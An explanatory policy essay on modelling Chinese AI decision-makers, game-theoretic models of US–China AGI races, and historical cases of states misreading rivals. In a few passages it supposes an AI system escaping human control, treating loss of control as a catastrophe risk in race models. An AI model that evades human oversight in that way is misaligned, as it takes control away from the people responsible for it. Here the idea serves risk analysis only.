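# How policymakers can model the views of Chinese officials, researchers and companies on AI

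## Who makes AI decisions in China and what it means to model them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Officials in each country base much of their AI policy, from export controls on chips to how much risk to accept for speed, on what they expect people in the other country to do. Americans debating AI policy often argue from such an expectation. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot.

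The claim that China will not slow down is a prediction about how leaders in Beijing and executives in Hangzhou or Shenzhen would respond to an American slowdown. They have not yet faced that choice, because no American slowdown has happened, and nobody can infer their answer from a count of chips. The claim could also be true for quite different reasons. Chinese leaders might want to build the most powerful AI before anyone else does. They might care little about that but refuse to trust an American promise. Or they might regard AI as a very good industrial tool and see no reason to slow down. The right American policy depends on which reason applies. A way to verify an American slowdown would matter a great deal to leaders who distrust Washington, but hardly at all to leaders determined to build the most powerful AI first. Experts dispute whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma,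 but settling that dispute would not tell us what the players believe. Thompson complains that very clever people around the industry admit they are not China experts and then defend American strategy by claiming that China will not slow down.

### What the leadership might be aiming at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Even national leaders use these terms loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said after the September 2026 summit that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence"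 in place of "artificial intelligence", which would extend the term to ordinary systems such as chatbots and spam filters. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, as distinct from advancing its frontier. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gave the example of the United States in the late nineteenth century, which invented rather little but was very good at putting European advances such as chemical engineering to use. China's AI+ policy, which its cabinet set out in August 2025, promotes the diffusion of AI across industry, science and government. A government can therefore care about AI more than about any other technology without trying to reach AGI first. Much of American policy depends on whether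 China's leadership is trying to do so.

### The four parts of a model

A model of a foreign actor is an explicit account of what a person or organization abroad wants, believes, knows and can do, that an analyst can use to predict the actor's choices.

- **Goals** are the outcomes the actor prefers, and how it trades them off. For a Chinese official these might include economic growth, the Communist Party's hold on power and military strength.
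- **Beliefs** are the actor's views of how the world works, such as how near AGI is, or whether an American laboratory could lose control of a system.
- **Information** is what the actor has observed or heard. Some of it is private information, meaning what an actor knows about its own aims or abilities and others cannot observe.
- **Constraints** are the limits on what it can do: chips, money, law, a superior's orders.

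Beliefs and information need separate entries because two people can read the same test result and draw opposite conclusions from it.

People with the same goal can make different decisions because they have different information. Suppose that late in 2024 an economic planner in Beijing and an engineer at DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, both wanted Chinese models to be as good as American ones. The engineer had watched an unreleased model improve for months and would keep working on it. The planner had seen only released models, which trailed the American ones, and would conclude that Chinese companies needed easier rules.

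The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. They then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and provincial authorities began screening DeepSeek's investors. On Carnegie's reading, the leaders favour growth when they think China is behind and control when they think it is strong, so officials loosened control in 2023 and tightened it in 2025 because the leaders' estimate of China's position had changed. An outsider who looked only at the rules might infer instead that their aims had changed. The weak economy of 2025 was a constraint that pushed them back towards growth, and Carnegie's researchers thought this made the next steps unusually hard to predict.

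Analysts who have no evidence for one of the four parts may be tempted to assume that a foreign actor shares their own goals and beliefs, an error called mirror imaging. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, observes that Chinese researchers tend to picture AGI arriving slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans picture a sudden explosion in software. China has a deep robotics supply chain but few advanced chips, and the reverse is true of America. Qian worries that people on each side imagine AGI in terms of what they already control, and so may fail to recognise what the other side is building. An American who looks for a Chinese AGI project only in giant data centres would be making this mistake.

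Wrongly assuming that another state is hostile can also make it hostile. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The American campaign against Iraq in 1991 had nothing to do with China, but according to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, it persuaded Chinese officers that their forces were decades behind, and China's leaders ordered a build-up for high-technology war.

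### Officials, researchers and companies

Officials, researchers and companies make most of the decisions. Among officials, Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, real power lies with the Communist Party, whose commissions and committees sit above or inside state bodies. Ministries write nearly all the rules.

| Body | Part in AI decisions |
|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Set the political direction, under Xi Jinping |
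| State Council (the cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang) | Issues the major development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and AI+ |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding rules; runs registration and pre-release testing of models |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads AI+ |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, technical standards and much of the testing |
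| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major national projects |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps to test for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy |
| People's Liberation Army | Develops and buys military AI; answers to the Party's Central Military Commission |

The real system is less tidy than a table suggests. Top leaders apparently gave the planning commission its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared, but they never announced it, and Sheehan cannot confirm how it works. He calls parts of his map informed speculation because outsiders can see little of how agencies compete for authority. Personal ties also matter. Sheehan judged Vice Premier He Lifeng, who once ran the planning commission, the most logical counterpart for the American Treasury secretary in any AI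 dialogue. In September 2026, He Lifeng led the Chinese side in talks that covered AI alongside trade and minerals, as Al Jazeera reported in *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). This was fairly easy to predict because the two men already handled economic relations, but it shows the kind of prediction such a map allows.

Researchers choose what to study and publish, and a few of them advise people in power. Their most visible channel is the Politburo study session, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes as a two-hour meeting that is mostly a lecture by an academic expert. The lecturer in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who also made policy suggestions, according to the official account translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Scientists do not all want the same thing.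 Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who leads one of China's top research teams, argued in an essay carried by Ding's newsletter that researchers should not even touch strong AI, a concept close to AGI.

Companies decide which models to train, how to use scarce computing power and whether to let anyone download the models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, have large businesses to protect. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are younger firms whose main work is building AI models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Chinese developers discuss AGI as a turning point in history less than Americans do, and names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions.

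### How influence runs between them

Orders on AI pass down from the central leadership. After Xi gave instructions on AI at the April 2025 study session, the industry ministry called a leadership meeting on June 3 to turn them into a programme, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. Provinces add their own targets. Carnegie cites Liaoning, which promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. That figure is a provincial government's bid for investment and approval, and an analyst who took it for the central leadership's intention would be mistaken.

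Scholars and companies also influence officials, most clearly in the 2023 regulation of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). That April, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu, the search company, which had just released a chatbot to a limited group of users, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions, and the planning commission was its second signatory, a position that indicates rank in the Chinese system. Ding had predicted the softening in his interview, published in June, because Chinese regulators often revise their drafts heavily, so the April draft was not a reliable guide to what the government would settle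 on.

Ministries also compete with one another. Sheehan writes that in 2024, foreign contacts indicated that China would need an AI safety institute before it could be considered for a new international network. Chinese specialists who cared about safety pressed for one, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations. The association's form seems to be the product of bargaining, so it is not a direct measure of how much Chinese leaders worry about AI.

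This is why it is a mistake to treat China as having a single view of AI. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries, and that China's political leaders do not judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. Both can be right, because Sheehan is describing politicians and Chorzempa is describing companies. There is still disagreement with Sheehan about the officials. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents frontier breakthroughs towards general intelligence and diffusion as twin pillars of the Party's approach.

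The shorthand has some justification, because the leadership can overrule companies. During its crackdown on technology companies from 2020, officials halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The leadership's views therefore matter most in predicting whether China would join an AI slowdown, and Liang's enthusiasm for AGI matters little. Liang is the better person to model when predicting what DeepSeek will train next year under the present rules.

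### Why access is hard

The Politburo publishes no minutes. Its April 2025 session was only its second on AI, after one in 2018, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, identifies a report by the state news agency Xinhua as the fullest public account of it. Chinese law also discourages people from telling foreigners more. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager 2026) describes a counter-espionage law that since July 2023 has covered illicitly providing documents and data related to national security, and a revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, that adds a category of "work secrets". Both laws are vague, so a Chinese engineer or official cannot be sure beforehand which answers to a foreigner's questions would break them, and it is safer to say less.

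Language is also a constant obstacle. *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official Chinese AI documents, lists 40 from 2017 to October 2026 and includes English summaries of those that nobody has translated.

Foreign users' access to Chinese databases can change. In April 2023 CNKI, a portal with an estimated 90 per cent or more of China's scholarly publications, cut foreign users off from dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Access had returned by April 2024. Around the time of the CNKI cutoff, the data company Wind stopped showing its corporate registry to clients outside mainland China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). Analysts use such records to trace who owns a company.

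The public record of Chinese policy is incomplete, and the gaps are not random. Messingschlager cites a finding that only about 80 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still work after two years, and that openness varies with whether a policy concerns daily life or national security. Censorship skews the record further, though it allows some criticism. Ding, for example, has translated a Tsinghua professor's attack on facial recognition in the Beijing metro. This bias makes it hard to tell from public documents whether China has a strategic AGI programme, because an analyst who counts them will find many on chatbots and factories and few on such a programme, whether or not one exists.

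Travel has become harder since the spring of 2026. Government agencies began requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, Bloomberg reported in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). New State Council rules that took effect on September 15 let officials bar citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, 黃 (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report in *怕都跑去美國？*, for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips. These restrictions are not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish how many people they cover.

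Foreigners can still visit China and learn things that chip statistics alone would miss. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, draws on a visit to a Shanghai AI conference and describes an industry working around its shortage of computing power. But unofficial dialogues (often called Track II), in which experts or former officials from two countries meet without formally speaking for their governments, become harder to hold abroad when some of the most useful participants need permission to leave China. Some analysts have turned to personas, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person or type of person would. Personas avoid the travel restrictions, but the underlying models learned about Chinese officials largely from the same incomplete public record.

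## Formal models of how beliefs about a rival change a technology race

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its models of technology races can help policymakers work out which beliefs of China's leaders would change the outcome, and how far a belief would have to shift before a government acted differently. The models contain no evidence about what those leaders want.

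### The rival's preferences decide the game

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race to AGI or to restrain themselves, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The table gives the payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

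Suppose the US government believes that China will hold back with probability p. If the United States also holds back, it gets 4 if China does the same and 0 if China races, for an expected payoff of 4p. If the United States races, it gets 3 if China holds back and 2 if China races, for an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.6, racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back 2.4, so the United States does better by racing even if it would much prefer that both sides hold back.

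If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p. That is more than 4p whatever p is, so no amount of confidence that China will hold back makes restraint worthwhile. This second game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Proof that the rival had stopped would be enough to solve the first game, which is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement would also need penalties.

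The number is 3 or 5 depending on what a country's leaders value and believe. Chinese leaders who wanted AI mainly for factories and hospitals might put it at 3, while leaders convinced that the first AGI would bring lasting dominance might put it at 5 or higher.

Washington does not know whether China's number is 5 or 3. If it is 5, China will race, so the chance that China restrains itself cannot exceed the chance that its number is 3. An American who puts the chance of a 3 at 60 per cent should race, even if both countries' numbers are in fact 3. A Chinese analyst who is equally unsure about Washington will reach the same conclusion. Both countries then get 2, and each takes the other's racing as proof that the other's number is 5. This is a security dilemma, and an observer who sees two states racing cannot tell from that alone whether they want to win or merely distrust each other.

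Much of the published disagreement is about what to include in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, slows capability growth, so each state cuts it to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster. The result follows from the assumption that leaders treat defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as remote, so an analyst can't use it to predict how leaders who see the two dangers differently would act.

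*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that the harm from a catastrophe may be greater than the benefit of a safe victory. The model produces four "worlds", depending on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be and on the gap between the two states.

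| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both fear disaster so much that racing gains them nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution; the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and fears disaster less |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of being overtaken outweighs fear of disaster, especially when the two are level |

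Thompson keeps hearing the argument that America cannot slow down because China will not. That argument is sound in the Preemption world, but it fails in the Subversion world, where the United States does better by pausing even though China races. Roussel and colleagues recognise that which world applies depends on how bad the players think each outcome would be, and they argue that losing control is coming to be seen as worse. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, from which nobody could infer the Politburo's view.

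### Speed, safety and luck

Besides racing or stopping, governments and laboratories can go a little faster by testing a little less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models that choice for two states developing a dangerous military technology.

1. Each state has a capability x, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It stands for things such as national income that a state cannot change much during a race.
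2. Each state picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. If it wins the race, s is also the chance that the technology works without a disaster.
3. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is k = x − s.
4. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, but luck plays a part. State 1's chance of winning is

   P₁ = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead in performance is worth. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is *enmity*, or how much worse a team finds its rival's safe victory than its own. At η = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

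State 1's expected payoff is therefore

u₁ = s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂.

Suppose one state's performance is 1.2 and the other's is 1.0. The first state wins about 55 per cent of the time when m = 1 and about 98 per cent of the time when m = 20.

This can tempt states to cut corners on safety. Two equal states with a capability of 1.9 and a safety level of 0.9 both perform at 1.0. If enmity is 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.495. If one lowers its safety to 0.7, its performance rises to 1.2. At m = 1, its expected payoff falls to 0.425, because the extra risk outweighs a slightly better chance of winning. At m = 20, its expected payoff rises to 0.689. But if m is 20 and enmity is only 0.1, the same cut lowers the payoff from 0.855 to 0.702. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans who feared a German atomic bomb would have accepted less risk if their competitor had been Britain.

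The model therefore uses two numbers to represent whether China's leadership is trying to reach AGI first. Enmity is how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be, and decisiveness, m, is how much a lead of a few months would affect the outcome. Someone who expects rapid recursive self-improvement would choose a high m, since a small lead would compound. A low m would suit those who think the contest depends on diffusion across the economy, and they would see little reason to skimp on testing to gain a few weeks.

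The model also lets governments differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind more, by analogy with research on wartime casualties, and find that a democracy takes more risk when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The size of this effect for China depends on how much Chinese leaders would mind an AI accident, which the casualty research did not measure.

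### What each side knows about the other's abilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, as may happen when nobody knows which research will work. With private information, each state knows its own capability but must guess its rival's. With public information, each state knows both capabilities.

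When each state knows only its own capability, weak states take more risks. A weak state guesses that its rival is probably stronger and cuts safety to compensate, while a strong state can be more careful. The danger comes from races that a weak state wins, which are usually races between two weak states. When capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the states. Two states that can see they are level both cut safety, but a state that can see it is far behind stops taking the risk, and the leader then feels less pressure to cut safety.

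Public knowledge therefore reduces danger in one way and increases it in another, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, secrecy is safer because a close contest is so dangerous. When luck matters more, even level rivals gain little from cutting corners, so openness is safer. In the case the paper plots (μ = 1.44, enmity = 0.9), the switch comes at m = 6. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has no particular reason to gamble.

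A release such as DeepSeek's R1 moves a race from private towards public information. On this model, the release made the race safer if luck still matters a lot in AI research, and more dangerous if a small lead is enough to win. Nobody has measured m, the parameter that captures this difference, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify, and propose inferring what states believe about it from how quickly and confidently they expect research to progress.

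An earlier model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), had led to a gloomier view of openness. In that model the team with the highest score always wins, which amounts to setting m at infinity and makes the formulas simple. With two teams and enmity e, each team's safety level is μ/2e if neither knows any capability, and x/(1 + e) if each knows only its own. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the other team divided by e. None of these levels can exceed 1. The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two sets of values.

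| Maximum capability and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2013 that information tends to increase the danger, though the second row shows that even their own model has exceptions when enmity is lower. The 2023 model adds luck, which makes the exceptions much more common. A government that accepted the 2013 conclusion without the 2023 correction might decide that it was safer for the United States and China to know less about each other's laboratories.

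Both models above describe a single moment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait until they understand a technology better, so a laggard may catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it takes the risk while still behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. This is in tension with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that evenly matched races can be the most dangerous. If Chinese hostility is high, *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the Emery-Xu model would have opposite implications for using US export controls to keep China slightly behind.

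Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make states willing to deploy versions they had been avoiding, which partly or wholly offsets the gain in safety. Sharing safety research with a rival could have this effect, but it doesn't necessarily.

These models have little historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer the launch of Sputnik in 1957 as a case of public information in a close race. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but sped it up after Sputnik and launched a satellite four months later. They contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and provoked no race. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it after it was finished, and each has other explanations. For instance, South Africa may have provoked no race because no neighbour had a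 comparable programme.

### When the unknown is what the rival intends

In the first two of these models, each side may be unsure how able its rival is, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues each side sees how much its rival knows about the technology. All three treat enmity as a fixed number that every side knows. The United States and China can arguably judge each other's ability better than each other's hostility, because they can test released models but not intentions.

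A hostile government would also announce that it means no harm, so theorists look for costly signals, which are actions that would require too great a sacrifice from a hostile state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this idea to AI, effectively from the Chinese point of view. They suppose that the United States may soon have AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling" them. Frightened rivals might attack first or develop AI recklessly to keep up, so the paper examines how Washington could convince them that it would hold back.

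The game has three stages. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. First, the United States sends a signal. The rival sees it and decides whether to start a preventive conflict, in which both sides lose c. If the rival does not, the United States acquires its advantage and chooses whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V, which is greater than c.

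Two kinds of signal work quite differently in this game.

- **Tying hands** means making a promise that would be expensive to break. If breaking it costs more than an aggressive government would gain by trampling its rival, even an aggressive government keeps its word. The rival never learns which type it faces, and it does not need to.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that a state pays whatever it does later, as when it spends money on mobilising troops to show resolve. These fail as a sign of restraint. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless.

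Tying hands faces what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. The penalty for breaking a promise must still deter the United States after it has become overwhelmingly strong, when other countries may be unable to punish it and sums that look large today may look trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative remedies is to keep large numbers of American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States would use them remotely and lose them if it broke its promise.

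The *type-shift problem* is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Leaders change their minds, elections replace them, and nobody has experience of holding that much power. Let q be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before the last stage. The rival's expected loss from waiting is qV, so it waits only if q is no greater than c/V. If it would lose 20 from a conflict (c) and 100 from being trampled (V), the highest q it will tolerate is 20 per cent.

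Patell and Guest give a reason to be less pessimistic than their game implies. The game assumes that the American advantage is certain to arrive, but a real rival would doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain it and that Washington would use it to trample others. Suppose Chinese leaders gave each of the first two points a 50 per cent chance. Even if they were certain of American hostility, they would put the overall chance of being trampled at 25 per cent, just above the 20 per cent threshold. A modest signal that lowered their estimate of hostile intent from 100 to 60 per cent would reduce the overall chance to 15 per cent, and they would hold back. If they were sure of the first two points, the same signal would reduce the overall chance only to 60 per cent and would not change their decision.

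That seems right but incomplete, and it supports modest measures, such as regular diplomacy, that would be useless if the threat were certain. But the room for such measures comes from doubt about the technology, and Patell and Guest expect the threat to become more salient if AI keeps advancing, so reassurance may be easiest now, while it seems least urgent.

The analysis concerns American promises, and adapting it to other countries remains future work. Policymakers could ask the same questions about a Chinese promise to slow down, namely how breaking it would hurt Beijing afterwards and whether later leaders would still want to keep it.

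### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Much of the fear these models describe depends on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that one country could get its way in every contest and keep that position indefinitely. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real but that he doubts superintelligence would give China such an advantage. He contrasted his view with that of the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who by Sheehan's account believes a superintelligent China could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave America permanently subservient. Sheehan added that specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

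The two halves of Sheehan's position are compatible. For a race to be a prisoner's dilemma, each side only has to prefer racing alone to joint restraint, and a large commercial or military lead could be enough reason to. The stakes would still be much lower than Bessent supposes, so less risk would be worth taking.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys the dispute over whether a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage. Those who expect one think that AI might find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Patell and Guest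 point out that the attacker must reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

Rendall and colleagues report the counterargument that people guessing at a superintelligence's military limits are like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not help the case for racing, because if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence could do to an enemy's submarines, nobody can be sure that its owner would control it.

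Whether states' beliefs about decisive advantage are true matters less for predicting their conduct than the beliefs themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that it might feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the competition as a race. A Treasury secretary who says that the winner takes everything gives Chinese listeners a reason to think that America's payoff for racing alone in the two-by-two game is 5.

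### Many players, many prizes and different games

All these models treat each country as a single player, which describes Chinese ministries and companies poorly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* instead models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and governments that influence the firms' incentives through policy, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Treating a country as a single player is a tolerable simplification when modeling an agreement between governments, but not when modeling one company's training plans.

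Foreigners may treat a rival's companies as part of its state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. An American laboratory's decision can therefore change Chinese beliefs about the US government even if no official was involved in it.

These models also have only one prize, and the race ends when someone wins it. That fits a bomb or a first satellite better than a technology that countries sell, copy and adapt over decades. If Beijing cares mostly about diffusion, it may not see AGI as a finish line. An American lead in frontier models would then be a nuisance to it, like a lead in any other important industry, and the value for enmity in the formula would be low. Enmity could rise if Chinese leaders came to think the United States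 would use its lead to cripple China's economy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states have the same value of m and that each knows the other has it. This may be the model's least realistic assumption. They suggest dropping it in future work, because a state that thinks its rival expects a decisive race might neglect safety even if it does not expect one itself. Under the payoff formula, a state that expects its rival to neglect safety also expects the rival's victory to end in disaster more often, so it has less to lose by taking risks itself. Chinese leaders who see AI as an industrial tool could still race if they thought Washington believed in a winner-takes-all contest. An analyst predicting their behavior therefore needs to estimate what they think Americans believe.

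## Historical cases of states misreading a rival

Governments have to guess what their rivals want and believe, and political scientists and historians have studied how the guesses go wrong.

### Why governments misread each other

People mostly perceive what they expect to perceive, and the political scientist Robert Jervis built his account of foreign-policy errors on this finding in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). In an experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed participants some playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. Participants took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Officials similarly tend to read an ambiguous report about a foreign government as matching what they already expect.

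Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. No theory fits every observation, and an analyst who gave up a well-supported view whenever a report contradicted it would learn nothing. But he thought officials err more often by keeping a view too long than by dropping it too soon. When contrary evidence arrives in small pieces, they can explain each one away.

He also proposed that officials tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some agencies consider suspicion their job and partly because assuming the worst feels safe. He thought they also overestimate how unified other states are, because they see a rival's final policy but not the bargaining behind it. In 1918, for example, the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to a foreign minister who belonged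 to the minority that favoured doing so.

People who mean no harm tend to assume that others know this, so they interpret a frightened rival's precautions as aggression. They also find it hard to notice that a rival may be "playing an entirely different game". For example, an American who expects AGI to determine the course of this century could fail to notice that the Politburo may not share that expectation.

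Finally, people often count evidence in favour of their own theory when another theory predicts it equally well. In April 1940 British and Norwegian officials knew that German ships were moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. They took the ships' early course as confirmation, although it would have been the same for an invasion, and were surprised when Germany invaded.

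Jervis warns against being too hard on people who turned out to be wrong. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but both men fitted each Nazi action to their existing beliefs. The mistaken view may even have had more evidence behind it at the time.

### The German atomic bomb

When chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939 that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 that showed how little the Germans had done.

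By 1944, the American bomb project was using 0.4 per cent of the country's output, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They also quote Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The original fear was arguably reasonable. Jervis points out that overrating a rival can be the better policy if underrating it would do far more harm, and a German bomb would have done the Allies great harm. Continuing the project after Strasbourg is harder to defend. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but nearly everyone else carried on, even though fear of a German bomb was what had started the project.

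### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States was. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of the missiles had begun, and in June CIA analysts accepted his statement as fact.

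In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, a joint estimate from August 1960, the US intelligence agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of Soviet missile production and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They relied partly on general ideas about Soviet strategy instead, and because those ideas differed from agency to agency, they reached very different numbers.

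| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Launchers forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | about 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had 40 missiles in 1961. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one.

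US Army intelligence had spotted the basic mistake in 1960. Much of the direct evidence came from searches for launch sites that found none, and the Army objected that its colleagues were setting this evidence aside as insufficient. British intelligence had much the same raw material and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, though it did poorly on shorter-range missiles. This suggests that the American figures resulted from assumptions as well as missing data.

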